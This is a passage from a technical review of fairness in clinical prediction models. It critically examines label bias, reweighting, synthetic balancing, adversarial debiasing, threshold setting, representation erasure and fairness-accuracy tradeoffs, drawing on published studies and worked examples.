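Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers need to change the labels and do not need new statistical techniques to remove the link between predictors and race. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that cost would have passed ordinary validation as a reliable measure, so finding a bad label takes some care. It doesn't have to take much data, since *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared the same three candidate labels using a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those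 available.

### Why reweighting cannot repair a wrong label

Take a set of patients whose records look the same to a model. Patient $i$ will cost $C_i$, the model predicts the same cost $f$ for all of them, and each has weight $w$ in training. Their part of the squared error is

$$w\sum_i (C_i - f)^2$$

This is smallest when $f$ is their average cost, whatever $w$ is. Suppose people with a certain illness cost $10,000 a year if they visit often and $6,000 if they find it hard to get an appointment. Giving the second group ten times the weight only makes the model more likely to predict $6,000 for them. A model too simple to fit both averages will predict a value between them, which the weights can shift, but it still predicts cost. A classifier built on a patient representation also learns the average cost of patients with each vector, however evenly pre-training treated the groups.

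Weights that depend on the outcome as well as the group do change the predictions. In a postpartum depression study reviewed by Huang and colleagues, reweighting raised the ratio of flag rates between Black and White women from 0.31 to 0.79 and cut the difference in true-positive rates from 19 percentage points to 2. But the weights would have had the same effect whether doctors had missed cases among Black women or the recorded difference was real.

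Correcting a label requires information from outside the record, including the share of cases that doctors miss. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that existing statistical corrections also rely on simplifying assumptions. For example, if doctors randomly miss half the cases of depression in one group, doubling that group's predicted risks corrects the error. If they mostly miss mild cases, doubling exaggerates the risk for patients with severe symptoms.

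The choice of inputs can still matter. *The Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, by Obermeyer and others, warns that a model trained to predict a biased stand-in "will be biased regardless of the input variables you include" (quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, 2021). *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) qualifies this by returning to the care-management problem. It trained simple and complex models to predict costs, then tested whether they identified people who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. When only the cost label was available, leaving out some predictors could improve both accuracy and equity. A plausible reason is that some details in a record, such as past spending, reflect access to care as well as illness. This gives fair pre-training some support, since a representation can also leave out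 such details.

### Synthetic patients

If the labels are sound but a group has few recorded cases, developers can add more. Theodorou, Danek and colleagues (2025), in *Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence*, describe a method called FairPlay:

1. Train a generative model on real records, each preceded by the patient's group and outcome.
2. Count the patients in every combination of group and outcome. Call the largest count $m$.
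3. For each other combination, with $n$ patients, generate $m-n$ synthetic records.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on the real and synthetic records together.

The researchers used five types of classifier to predict hospital deaths from 164,864 eICU records and 190,252 MIMIC-IV records. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of deaths that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. When they balanced only the outcome, the average F1 score rose from 0.376 to 0.457 in eICU and from 0.296 to 0.329 in MIMIC-IV. They then balanced the groups as well and divided the minority groups' F1 scores by the majority's, so a ratio of 1 means equal performance.

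| Data and attribute | Original data | FairPlay | Discarding records to balance the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, age | 0.772 | 1.038 | 0.961 |
| eICU, sex | 0.971 | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| MIMIC-IV, race | 1.217 | 1.197 | 1.203 |
| MIMIC-IV, insurance | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.922 |

Only the change for age is large. Discarding records gave similar ratios, but doing so to balance the outcome alone cut the average F1 score in MIMIC-IV to 0.109.

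FairPlay did not raise AUROC, so the models ranked patients no better than before. The gain in F1 probably came from a change in the effective cut-off. If a share $p$ of patients die and balancing raises this to one half, the odds that a well-fitted model predicts are multiplied by $(1-p)/p$. With the 8.8% death rate in eICU, a patient with a true risk of 8.8% then gets a prediction of 50%. Keeping the cut-off at 50% is therefore like lowering it to about 9% on the original model. The random forest's results fit this explanation. Its F1 rose from 0.272 to 0.487, which accounted for more than half of the eICU gain, and discarding records gave the same 0.487. Theodorou and colleagues consider it an advantage that hospitals do not have to adjust the cut-off themselves, but anyone who reads the balanced model's scores as risks will greatly overestimate patients' risk of death.

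Balancing within groups also means that, if the model can tell the groups apart, a score of 50% corresponds to a true risk equal to the death rate in the patient's group. If the death rate is 20% in group A and 10% in group B, a 50% threshold would flag a patient in B with a true risk of 15% but not a patient in A with the same risk.

The F1 ratio is also a questionable measure of fairness, because F1 depends on how common the outcome is. In the earlier example, both groups have a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, but the F1 score is 0.73 for A and 0.59 for B. FairPlay cannot correct a wrong label, because its generator learns from the recorded outcomes. If doctors underdiagnose a group, the synthetic patients will have the same missing diagnoses.

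### Adversarial training with a known outcome

Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, used an adversary for a single task, screening emergency patients for COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. They dealt with the labels first, because tests were scarce and imperfect in the first wave and an untested patient might have been infected. They used 701 patients with positive tests as cases and drew the uninfected patients from 114,957 hospital visits before the pandemic.

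One network predicts infection. The adversary receives that prediction and the patient's true infection status, and tries to guess the patient's ethnicity. The first network minimises

$$L = L_P + \frac{L_P}{L_A} - \alpha L_A$$

where $L_P$ is its own error, $L_A$ is the adversary's error and $\alpha$ sets the importance of fairness. The middle term steers training in the right direction at the start and fades as the adversary gets worse. Giving the adversary the true status makes equalized odds the target, as in the method of Madras and colleagues, so training depends on having the label.

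The team trained the model at Oxford and tested it on 72,223 admissions at four English hospital groups. They measured unfairness as the standard deviation of the true-positive and false-positive rates across ethnic groups. For true-positive rates, the standard deviation fell from 3.9 to 2.2 percentage points at Oxford but by only 0.1 points at each of the other three hospital groups. For false-positive rates, it fell by up to 1.2 points and was unchanged at Portsmouth. AUROC fell by at most 0.010. The improvements are small, and the study reports no confidence intervals for them. At three of the four hospital groups, between 10% and 22% of patients had no stated ethnicity, and the model treated them as a separate group.

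In *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning* (2023), largely the same team compared more methods on this task. Weighting patients by the inverse frequency of their ethnic group, as the Fair Patient Model does in pre-training, did not improve equalized odds overall. For boosted decision trees at Portsmouth, it raised the spread in true-positive rates from 13.3 to 21.4 points. The adversarial model had smaller spreads there than an ordinary network, but it flagged 40.5% of uninfected patients, compared with 36.9% for the ordinary network.

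The figures from Bedfordshire, the smallest test site, may be imprecise. The spread in true-positive rates under adversarial training was 9.5 points in the first study and less than 0.1 in the second. The second study may have handled the ethnic groups differently, but only 144 patients at this site had COVID-19 in the first study, so chance could also produce large differences.

### Cut-offs set by benefit and harm

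Developers can also leave the model alone and change how staff use its predictions. Suppose treating a patient who would otherwise become ill brings a benefit $B$, and treating one who would not causes a harm $H$. Treatment is worthwhile on average when $pB > (1-p)H$, where $p$ is the patient's risk. The cut-off is then

$$t = \frac{H}{B+H}$$

If the benefit is four times the harm, the cut-off $t$ is 20%. Where treatment works equally well in every group, this is a reason to use the same cut-off for everyone, even if flag rates or error rates then differ. A shared cut-off conflicts with balancing methods that in effect apply different cut-offs to different groups.

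A shared cut-off is fair in this sense only if the predicted risks are right within each group. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives an example with 50 men and 50 women and a cut-off of 50%. The model is calibrated for the whole population, but it gives ten men a risk of 80% when their real risk is 40%. Treating those ten does more harm than good, so the men would be better off if nobody used the model. The model also harms the women, but in a different way. The remedy is to recalibrate the model by replacing each score with the outcome rate among local patients in the same group who had that score. This requires enough cases in each group and knowledge of each new patient's group.

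*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises work on statin prescribing by Pfohl and colleagues, who advise against using fairness terms in training and favour adjusting cut-offs afterwards. Hospitals can adjust cut-offs even when they cannot retrain the model. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* recommends such adjustments for models bought from a vendor.

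Comparing the resulting benefit between groups takes some care. The standard measure, net benefit, is

$$NB = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{FP}{N}$$

where $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of correct flags and false alarms among $N$ patients. In the example of 30-day deaths, with a cut-off of 20%, it is 0.14 in group A and 0.058 in group B. Group A appears better off, but only because it has more deaths to prevent. If nobody received treatment, net benefit would be zero in both groups, although twice as many people in A would die.

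*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) therefore takes each group's underlying risk into account. If a healthy untreated patient counts as 1, an untreated patient who dies as 0, and treatment prevents a share $\lambda$ of deaths, a group's average outcome is

$$1 - \pi + \lambda NB$$

where $\pi$ is its death rate without treatment. With $\lambda = 0.25$, this gives 0.835 for A and 0.914 for B. The model helps A more, yet A remains worse off, which could justify spending more on its care.

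Cut-offs also depend on value judgements that outcome labels don't contain. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses "omitted payoffs bias", which arises when a decision should depend on factors that the predicted outcome leaves out. The care-management programme, for example, assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from extra help. If some of them were too ill to benefit, the programme would direct help to the wrong people even with a perfect measure of health.

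### The reply from supporters of fair pre-training

Supporters of fair pre-training answer that a correction helps nobody if hospitals never make it. The cost algorithm was a typical product from a leading company, and its bias became known only because outside researchers obtained its inputs, its predictions and patients' later outcomes. In the review by Huang and colleagues, two of the eight studies that found racial bias did not try to reduce it. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* found 267 papers that tried to correct some kind of bias, but only 31 adjusted a model's outputs. Of the 96 that changed the data, 82 altered the balance of patients, for example by resampling or reweighting, which does not fix a wrong label.

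These figures describe research papers, so they are weak evidence of how often hospitals skip corrections. They also weaken the case for fair pre-training somewhat, because a hospital that does not check its predictions will not notice if a supposedly fair representation fails on its task.

A second difficulty is that group-specific recalibration requires every hospital using the model to know each patient's demographic group, whereas a pre-training team could collect this information once. Not every task-specific correction has this problem. The relabelled cost models did not use race as an input, and the researchers needed it only to check the results. A single cut-off based on benefit and harm does not need group data either, provided the predicted risks are already correct in each group.

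Evidence from medical images suggests that the representation can affect how much harm bad labels do. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes training ten models on data with 25% of one group's positive cases relabelled as negative and ten on the original data, then testing all of them on correct labels. Where a classifier could not easily tell the groups apart (AUROC below 0.9), the false labels did not significantly reduce accuracy, because the model mostly learned one rule for everyone and the other group's correct labels outweighed the errors. Where the groups were easier to tell apart, the underdiagnosed group lost more accuracy. Making groups harder to tell apart might therefore protect against some underdiagnosis, although the experiment compared different data sets and attributes and did not remove group information from a representation. The protection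 also depends on most labels being right, so it would not have helped with the cost algorithm, whose label measured the wrong thing for everyone.

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove that fair representations have fundamental limits when test patients come from the same distribution as training patients. They argue that researchers should analyse the sources of bias in the data more closely. Whether the training and test distributions match helps explain the image experiment, in which the training labels were biased but the test labels were correct.

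The strongest point in the reply is that corrections made after pre-training cannot recover information the encoder has discarded. Suppose half the patients in a small group have a 5% risk of death and half have a 35% risk, but the encoder gives them all the same vector. Even with correct labels and perfect calibration, a classifier will give them all a risk of 20%. Neither changing the cut-off nor retraining only the last layer on balanced data can separate the two halves. Obermeyer and colleagues could improve the predictions by changing the label because the insurance claims still contained each patient's diagnoses and medications. A hospital that keeps only patients' vectors can make the same correction only if the vectors retain that information.

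## Whether hiding demographic information makes predictions fairer

Hiding group membership completely would guarantee demographic parity, which means that the model flags patients in each group at the same rate. In practice, some information about group membership usually remains, and hospitals often care more about missed cases than about equal flag rates. Only experiments can show whether hiding sex or race imperfectly makes predictions fairer.

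### How much patient vectors reveal

Models can encode demographic information that is missing from their inputs. In *Learning and DiSentangling Patient Static Information from Time-series Electronic HEalth Record (STEER)*, Liao and Voldman (2023) trained nine networks on intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV, using only measurements that change over time. Three networks predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. The other six predicted the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, a day ahead. The researchers then trained a small classifier on vectors from inside each network to predict 18 fixed patient characteristics. The table gives the AUROC for three of these characteristics.

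| Attribute | From the original measurements | From the networks' vectors | Same models applied to eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.857 | 0.823–0.851 | 0.654–0.729 |
| Age, above or below 67 | 0.876 | 0.845–0.869 | 0.722–0.786 |
| Race, Black or White | 0.833 | 0.767–0.810 | 0.709–0.767 |

The vectors kept nearly all the demographic information in the measurements, and much of the pattern also held in eICU, which covers many hospitals. Liao and Voldman did not investigate which measurements reveal demographic information. Haemoglobin and creatinine, both of which doctors need, could plausibly reveal sex because they tend to be higher in men.

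These networks learned from outcome labels, so their vectors are not pre-trained in the strict sense. But predicting death requires less information about a patient's sex than rebuilding the whole record does, so vectors from ordinary pre-training probably reveal at least as much about it.

The researchers also fed the 18 characteristics directly into one of the SOFA models, and its error did not fall. They take this as further evidence that the measurements already contained this information. But the error would also not fall if sex and race did not help predict organ failure, in which case the network would encode both attributes without using them.

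### Moving the information into a separate part of the vector

STEER is also the name of the method that Liao and Voldman propose as a remedy. It is a variational autoencoder whose vector has two parts. One part, $b$, is meant to hold the sensitive attribute $a$, and the other, $z$, is meant to hold everything else. For one attribute and a record of $T$ hours, training maximises

$$\frac{\beta}{T}\,ELBO + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(a \mid b)\right] - \gamma\,KL\left(q(z,b)\,\Vert\,q(z)\,q(b)\right) - \theta L_{task}$$

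The ELBO combines the reconstruction and bell-curve terms that the variational fair autoencoder also uses. The second term trains $b$ to predict the attribute. The third penalises any statistical dependence between $z$ and $b$, which an adversary estimates during training. The last is the error in predicting the SOFA score. After training, a hospital can discard $b$ and build its models on $z$, without needing demographic data for new patients.

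With the best settings, $b$ predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.817, age with 0.841 and race with 0.755. Liao and Voldman describe these scores as 90.6–96.0% of those achieved with the original measurements. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so a better comparison uses only the amount above 0.5, which gives 77% for race and about 90% for sex and age. These percentages measure how much demographic information $b$ captured, not how much was removed from $z$. Liao and Voldman report no test in the main text of how well $z$ still predicts demographics.

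A vector $z$ can be independent of $b$ and still reveal a demographic attribute. Suppose $z$ and $b$ are independent draws from a standard bell curve, and a patient is male whenever their sum is above zero. Each number alone then predicts sex with an AUROC of 0.83. The penalty would be zero, but the vector the hospital keeps would still reveal sex. Independence from $b$ would be enough only if $b$ captured everything about the attribute, and the figures above show that it did not.

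Hiding one attribute at a time reduced accuracy only slightly. The typical error in the SOFA score rose from 1.69 points to between 1.73 and 1.76, or by 2.4–4.1%. Liao and Voldman (2024) add in the journal version that clinical guidelines typically work with differences of about 2 points, so few decisions would change. Hiding sex, age and race together raised the error more, to 1.90. Putting a much heavier weight on predicting the attributes raised it to 2.91 and improved separation only slightly. The main text does not report performance by demographic group, so the experiments do not show whether STEER makes any prediction fairer.

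### A direct test on clinical notes

In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested both how well demographic information was hidden and how fair the predictions were. They continued pre-training SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, on the notes in MIMIC-III.

This training changed the model's associations as well as its vocabulary. The researchers gave the model sentences with the word for the patient's sex left out, such as one describing an 82-year-old with high blood pressure. They then compared the probabilities of male and female words, after adjusting for how likely each was without the diagnosis. The difference was significant for two of eight medical topics in SciBERT, and for seven after training on the notes, mostly favouring male words. High blood pressure is about equally common in women and men in the population, but the hospital's discharge notes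 mention it more often for men.

The team then pre-trained a second version with an adversary trained to predict the patient's sex, using a gradient reversal layer, as FairTFM does. This step used no outcome labels, so it is fair pre-training in the strict sense. The team then tested the model on real predictions.

The researchers tested 57 predictions. One was death in hospital, and the other 56 came from 28 diagnosis tasks, each attempted once with all of a patient's notes and once with only the first note. They froze the language model and, for each task, trained a small neural network on the model's vectors, the patient's age and three severity scores. They then counted the tasks on which the difference between women and men was statistically significant.

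| Measure compared between the sexes | Significant gaps, ordinary pre-training | Significant gaps, with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged | 25 | 25 |
| Share of true cases flagged (recall) | 13 | 9 |
| Share of non-cases left unflagged (specificity) | 20 | 20 |

The fall from 13 to 9 is weak evidence of an improvement. With 57 tests at the usual 5% level, about three would look significant by chance, and the original model had only six significant recall gaps after correction for multiple testing. The paper doesn't report a corrected count for the sex-debiased model. The count also doesn't reflect the size of the gaps, so it can fall when a gap shrinks only slightly.

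Adversaries for other attributes did no better. Before correction for multiple comparisons, the number of significant recall gaps between English speakers and others stayed at seven. The number of tasks on which Black patients were flagged at a significantly different rate from another group rose from 18 to 24, and the number of tasks with a recall gap for Medicare patients rose from 33 to 34.

Adversarial training also failed to hide patients' sex. The encoder learned to fool the adversary, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the vectors still identified sex with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.917 after ordinary pre-training. This classifier's precision and recall suggest how unfair predictions from these vectors could still be. If 56% of the test patients were men, as in the largest group of tasks, flagging the patients it picked out would create a parity gap of roughly 50 percentage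 points, down from about 60.

Zhang and colleagues offer several explanations:

- The adversary was a three-layer network and may have been too weak for an encoder as large as BERT. Training an adversary of similar size is not feasible.
- It saw only the vector that summarises a whole passage. The vectors of individual words were outside its reach, which matters for tasks such as finding drug names in a text.
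- Even a successful adversary would have pushed predictions towards demographic parity, which the researchers consider a problematic goal in healthcare. Using an adversary during fine-tuning could aim at other criteria.

The choice of layers may also have contributed. The adversary apparently acted on the summary vector of the last layer, while the classifiers used the summary vectors of the last four, so three-quarters of their input from the language model was not directly trained to hide demographic information.

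The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a modest adversary in pre-training is not enough, and weaker evidence about what hiding demographic information completely would achieve. The adversary reduced predictive performance only slightly. The AUROC for death fell from 0.867 to 0.860, and the models with and without the adversary performed almost identically on the diagnoses.

### Linear concept erasure

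Linear concept erasure edits finished vectors with a single formula, without using an adversary or retraining the encoder. It aims to prevent any linear classifier from predicting the attribute better than a classifier that gives everyone the same answer. For two groups, this holds exactly when the groups have the same average vector.

The standard method, least-squares concept erasure, comes from *LEACE* (2023), which derives the smallest edit that achieves this. Let $\mu$ be the average vector of all patients, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the vectors, and $\delta$ the difference between the two group averages. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the edited vector is

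$$h' = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

The fraction measures how far the patient's vector points towards one group. Subtracting that multiple of $\delta$ removes one direction and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Fitting the formula requires demographic labels, but new patients don't need them. If every patient's group is known, an even smaller edit is to subtract what a linear regression on group membership predicts, which moves both group averages to the overall average.

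The guarantee is exact only for the patients used to fit the formula, and it covers only linear classifiers. A nonlinear classifier may still predict the attribute, as with the matched averages in *Learning Fair Representations*.

### Overall erasure and erasure within each outcome

Erasing an attribute across all patients is different from erasing it among patients with the same outcome. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when the attribute and the outcome are associated, linear erasure can do both only if the vectors lose all linear information about the outcome.

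The death rates of 20% in group A and 10% in group B from the earlier examples are enough to show why. Suppose a linear score averages 10 points among survivors and 60 among patients who die, in both groups. Within each outcome, the average score does not depend on the group. But the average over everyone is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 60 = 20$ in A and $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 60 = 15$ in B. In general the difference is

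$$(p_A - p_B)(g_1 - g_0)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the death rates, and $g_1$ and $g_0$ are the average scores of patients who die and of survivors. Overall erasure requires this difference to be zero. If the death rates differ, either $g_1$ equals $g_0$, which makes the score useless on average, or the averages within each outcome have to differ between the groups. A simple way to satisfy overall erasure is to lower every score in A by 2.5 and raise every score in B by the same amount:

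| Average score | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Patients who die | 60 | 60 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Everyone | 20 | 15 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

Patients who die in group A now score 5 points lower on average than those who die in group B. With a single cut-off, the hospital would tend to miss more deaths in group A, which has more of them. The conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds therefore already exists in the averages of the vectors, before anyone trains a classifier. He and colleagues prove a matching result for erasure that also works against nonlinear classifiers, so stronger erasure would not resolve the conflict.

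They tested the theorem on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The outcome was a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was the chest tube used to treat it. After erasure, a linear classifier could no longer detect the tube in the data used for fitting. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a new classifier still detected it with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870. A linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to find than untreated ones. Subtracting the regression on the attribute made the tube easier for a nonlinear classifier to detect within each diagnosis than in the original vectors.

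He and colleagues then erased information about the tube separately within each diagnosis. The probe's AUROC recovered to 0.865, while detection of the tube within a diagnosis stayed about the same, at 0.767. This version is the linear counterpart of equalized odds. Fitting it requires the outcome label, so it is specific to one task and cannot protect a representation meant for hundreds.

The conflict is much milder for most demographic attributes. Of the X-rays with a chest tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others, a difference of 77 percentage points. In the Fair Patient Model's cohort, death rates within 30 days differed between the sexes by about 1 point. Heart disease falls in between. In the MIMIC-III notes that Zhang and colleagues used, recorded coronary disease differs by 12 points between women and men, and their model predicts it with an AUROC of 0.867.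 He and colleagues give an approximation for how well a linear score ranks cases in one group against non-cases in the other after overall erasure:

$$\Phi\left((1 \mp \beta)\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the difference in disease rates, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and AUROC is the value within each group before erasure, assumed equal in both. If the AUROC is about 0.867 within each sex, erasure would lower it to 0.84 when the cases come from the sex with more heart disease and raise it to 0.89 when they come from the other sex. The two values, equal before erasure, would then differ by almost 6 points, to the disadvantage of the sex with more heart disease.

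### A case where erasure reduced a gap

Linear erasure can also help, though the evidence here is indirect because it comes from images rather than health records. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, erased sex, race and age together from the vectors of two image models and trained small neural networks to diagnose chest X-rays. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with a finding whom the model labelled as having none, and compared each age group with patients aged 60 to 80.

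| Underdiagnosis gap | BiomedCLIP: before | After | RAD-DINO: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 points | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Aged 40 to 60 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Black compared with White patients | 9.5 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

The reduction for patients under 40 appeared in all three BiomedCLIP training runs, with a 95% interval of 7.3 to 15.3 points. The racial gap also shrank with BiomedCLIP, but the interval for that change includes zero. Average AUROC fell by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO.

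A plausible explanation is that the diagnostic networks had treated signs of youth as evidence of health. Removing the age direction would then make them more likely to report a finding in a young patient and less likely to report one in a very old patient. The second effect seems to have occurred with BiomedCLIP, where patients over 80 were underdiagnosed 2.7 points less often than the comparison group before the removal and 3.5 points more often after it. The paper does not report whether healthy young patients received more false alarms.

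Much of the demographic information remained after erasure. A nonlinear classifier identified sex from the erased RAD-DINO vectors with an AUROC of 0.994, almost unchanged from 0.998. For age, the AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.692 with RAD-DINO and from 0.820 to 0.561 with BiomedCLIP, the model with the larger improvement in fairness. The diagnostic networks were also nonlinear, so they could have used the remaining information. They evidently relied on it less, so even incomplete erasure can change predictions.

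One limitation is that Askari and Golnari fitted the erasure on all patients, including those in the test set, because they wanted to study its effect rather than build a product. Another is that three training runs give only a rough idea of the uncertainty.

### Encoding an attribute and using it

For a linear probe, the distinction between encoding and use is easy to write down. With weights $w$, the average score before conversion to a probability differs between the groups by

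$$w \cdot (\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average vectors of the two groups. If the groups' averages differ in any entry, the vector encodes group membership in a linear way. The score depends on the difference only if the weights point partly in the same direction. Suppose the first entry of a vector records heart failure and the second records sex, and heart failure is equally common in women and men. A probe that gives the second entry a weight of zero has the same average score for both sexes, although anyone could read each patient's sex from the vector. Erasure sets $\mu_A - \mu_B$ to zero and so removes this difference for every probe at once, including those that never had one.

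How strongly a model encodes an attribute doesn't reliably indicate how much a classifier relies on it. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, erased age and sex from the vectors of six image models and measured how much AUROC a disease classifier lost. On one set of retinal photographs, the vectors from DINOv2, a general-purpose model, explained 34% of the variation in age, compared with 65% for RETFound, a model pre-trained on retinal images. Yet erasure reduced AUROC more for the glaucoma classifier built on DINOv2 (by 0.090) than for the one built on RETFound (by 0.057). On a second set of photographs, the DINOv2 classifier lost the least AUROC of the three compared.

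Such a loss could arise either because the classifier used age as a substitute for disease, or because the disease changes the eye in the same way that ageing does, so that erasing age also erases signs of illness. To distinguish these causes, Sharma paired each patient who had the disease with a healthy patient of nearly the same age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex. Age no longer predicts the diagnosis within such pairs, so any loss that remains should come from erasing real signs of disease. In all 12 combinations of model and disease, the remaining loss was smaller than 0.005, the smallest effect the test can reliably detect. The classifiers had mostly been using the patients' demographics. In the first set of photographs, this was partly because the healthy volunteers happened to be younger than the patients. A classifier trained on those photographs would give healthy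 older people scores that are too high.

A model's use of demographic information can also change while its overall accuracy stays the same. When Sharma fine-tuned RETFound on that data set, the AUROC for glaucoma stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between the glaucoma score and age among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. A hospital that had checked only the original vectors would have missed this increase.

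Weak encoding limits how unequal flag rates can become, which is the basis of the parity guarantee, but flag rates need not be unequal when encoding is strong. Liao and Voldman make the same point about their own results, writing that learning demographic information "does not necessarily lead to unfair consequences". An AUROC of 0.85 for sex means that a classifier could treat women and men very differently. Whether it does depends on the task, the training labels and the cut-off, and can be checked by comparing its errors between groups.

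Some uses of group information are justified. When death rates differ between groups, the patient vectors must also differ between groups for the predicted risks to be calibrated for each group. A representation that completely hid group membership would make this impossible.

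## What fairness costs in accuracy and calibration

Hiding group membership completely reduces accuracy as well as calibration. When outcome rates differ between groups, classifiers must make some errors, and *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) calculates the minimum. This minimum holds for every training method, but actual error can be higher, so experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy real clinical models lose.

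### The minimum error under demographic parity

Let $p_g$ be the share of group $g$ that has the outcome and $q_g$ the share that the model flags. The error rate $e_g$ counts missed cases and false alarms together. If 20% of a group die and the model flags 15%, it must miss at least 5% of the group. If it flags 25%, at least 5% of the group are false alarms. In general

$$|p_g - q_g| \le e_g$$

The difference between the two outcome rates can be no larger than the sum of three steps: from $p_A$ to $q_A$, from $q_A$ to $q_B$, and from $q_B$ to $p_B$. The first and third are at most $e_A$ and $e_B$, so

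$$e_A + e_B \ge |p_A - p_B| - |q_A - q_B|$$

Under exact demographic parity, the last term is zero, so the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in their outcome rates. One group must therefore have an error rate of at least half that difference, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) also notes.

For sex and short-term mortality, this minimum is low. In the MIMIC-III cohort of Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 16.6% of women and 15.4% of men died within 30 days, so the error rates for women and men must add up to at least 1.2 percentage points. The Fair Patient Model was wrong for about 16% of patients, so the bound made no practical difference.

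In the MIMIC-III cohort that Pfohl and colleagues used, 3.9% of the 1,345 patients under 30 died in hospital, compared with 14.0% of the 7,361 patients aged 75 or over. If a model flags the same share of each group, its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 10.1 percentage points. Suppose a hospital wanted equal flag rates from a model that could predict every death. If the model flagged only 3.9% of the older patients, it would miss about 746 of their 1,031 deaths. If it instead flagged 14.0% of the younger patients, it would raise about 136 false alarms. Those false alarms would affect only 1.6% of the two groups combined, but 10% of the younger patients. Zhao and Gordon warn that overall accuracy can hide a large error in a minority group in this way.

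The bound does not determine how much accuracy an imperfect model would lose. In the earlier example with death rates of 20% and 10%, the model's error rates are 12% and 11%, which total 23 points. With the model's parity gap of 7 points, the bound requires a total of only 3. A model with that many errors might be able to equalise its flag rates without making many more.

The bound also applies to representations. A classifier's parity gap can't exceed the total variation distance between the two groups' vectors, so the groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their outcome rates minus this distance. This minimum rises as the vectors become more similar, and it also depends on the task. If the vectors of women and men matched exactly, it would be 1.2 percentage points for 30-day death in MIMIC-III, but 12 points for coronary disease as recorded in the hospital's notes.

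Zhao and Gordon also measured the loss of accuracy on US census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned that much, along with an adversary trained to predict sex from the network's last hidden layer.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
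| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 2.8 |

Removing most of the parity gap lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Raising the adversary's weight from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and narrowed the gap by only 0.4. The difference in error rates between the sexes fell only from 11.5 points without the adversary to 11.2 with the largest weight.

### Why the bound does not apply to equalized odds

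A perfect model catches every case and raises no false alarms in any group, so it satisfies equalized odds whatever the groups' outcome rates are. The proof above does not apply to this criterion because it lets flag rates differ between groups.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) compared removing information about sex across all patients with removing it within each outcome, on two diagnostic tasks. Removing it within each outcome gave a higher average AUROC, smaller equalized-odds gaps and better calibration in the worst-calibrated group, but larger parity gaps.

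Equalized odds can still make an imperfect model less accurate. To satisfy it at every cut-off, a model must have the same ROC curve (true-positive rate plotted against false-positive rate) in each group, and therefore the same AUROC. If the model ranks patients better in one group than in another, and training cannot improve the poorer ranking, the better one has to get worse.

### Performance under growing fairness penalties

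Pfohl and colleagues measured how making models fairer affects their accuracy and calibration in 25 combinations of database, outcome and sensitive attribute. Nine used Stanford hospital records (198,644 patients), four used US insurance claims (about 8.1 million patients) and twelve used MIMIC-III (26,170 patients). The outcomes were death, long stays and readmission within 30 days, and the attributes were age, sex and, except in the claims data, race.

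For each combination, they trained neural networks to minimise

$$L_{prediction} + \lambda R$$

where $R$ measures how far the predicted risks violate demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds. One version of $R$ compares the groups' whole distributions of predictions, and another compares only their averages. The weight $\lambda$ took ten values between 0.001 and 10, so the researchers could follow each model as the penalty grew.

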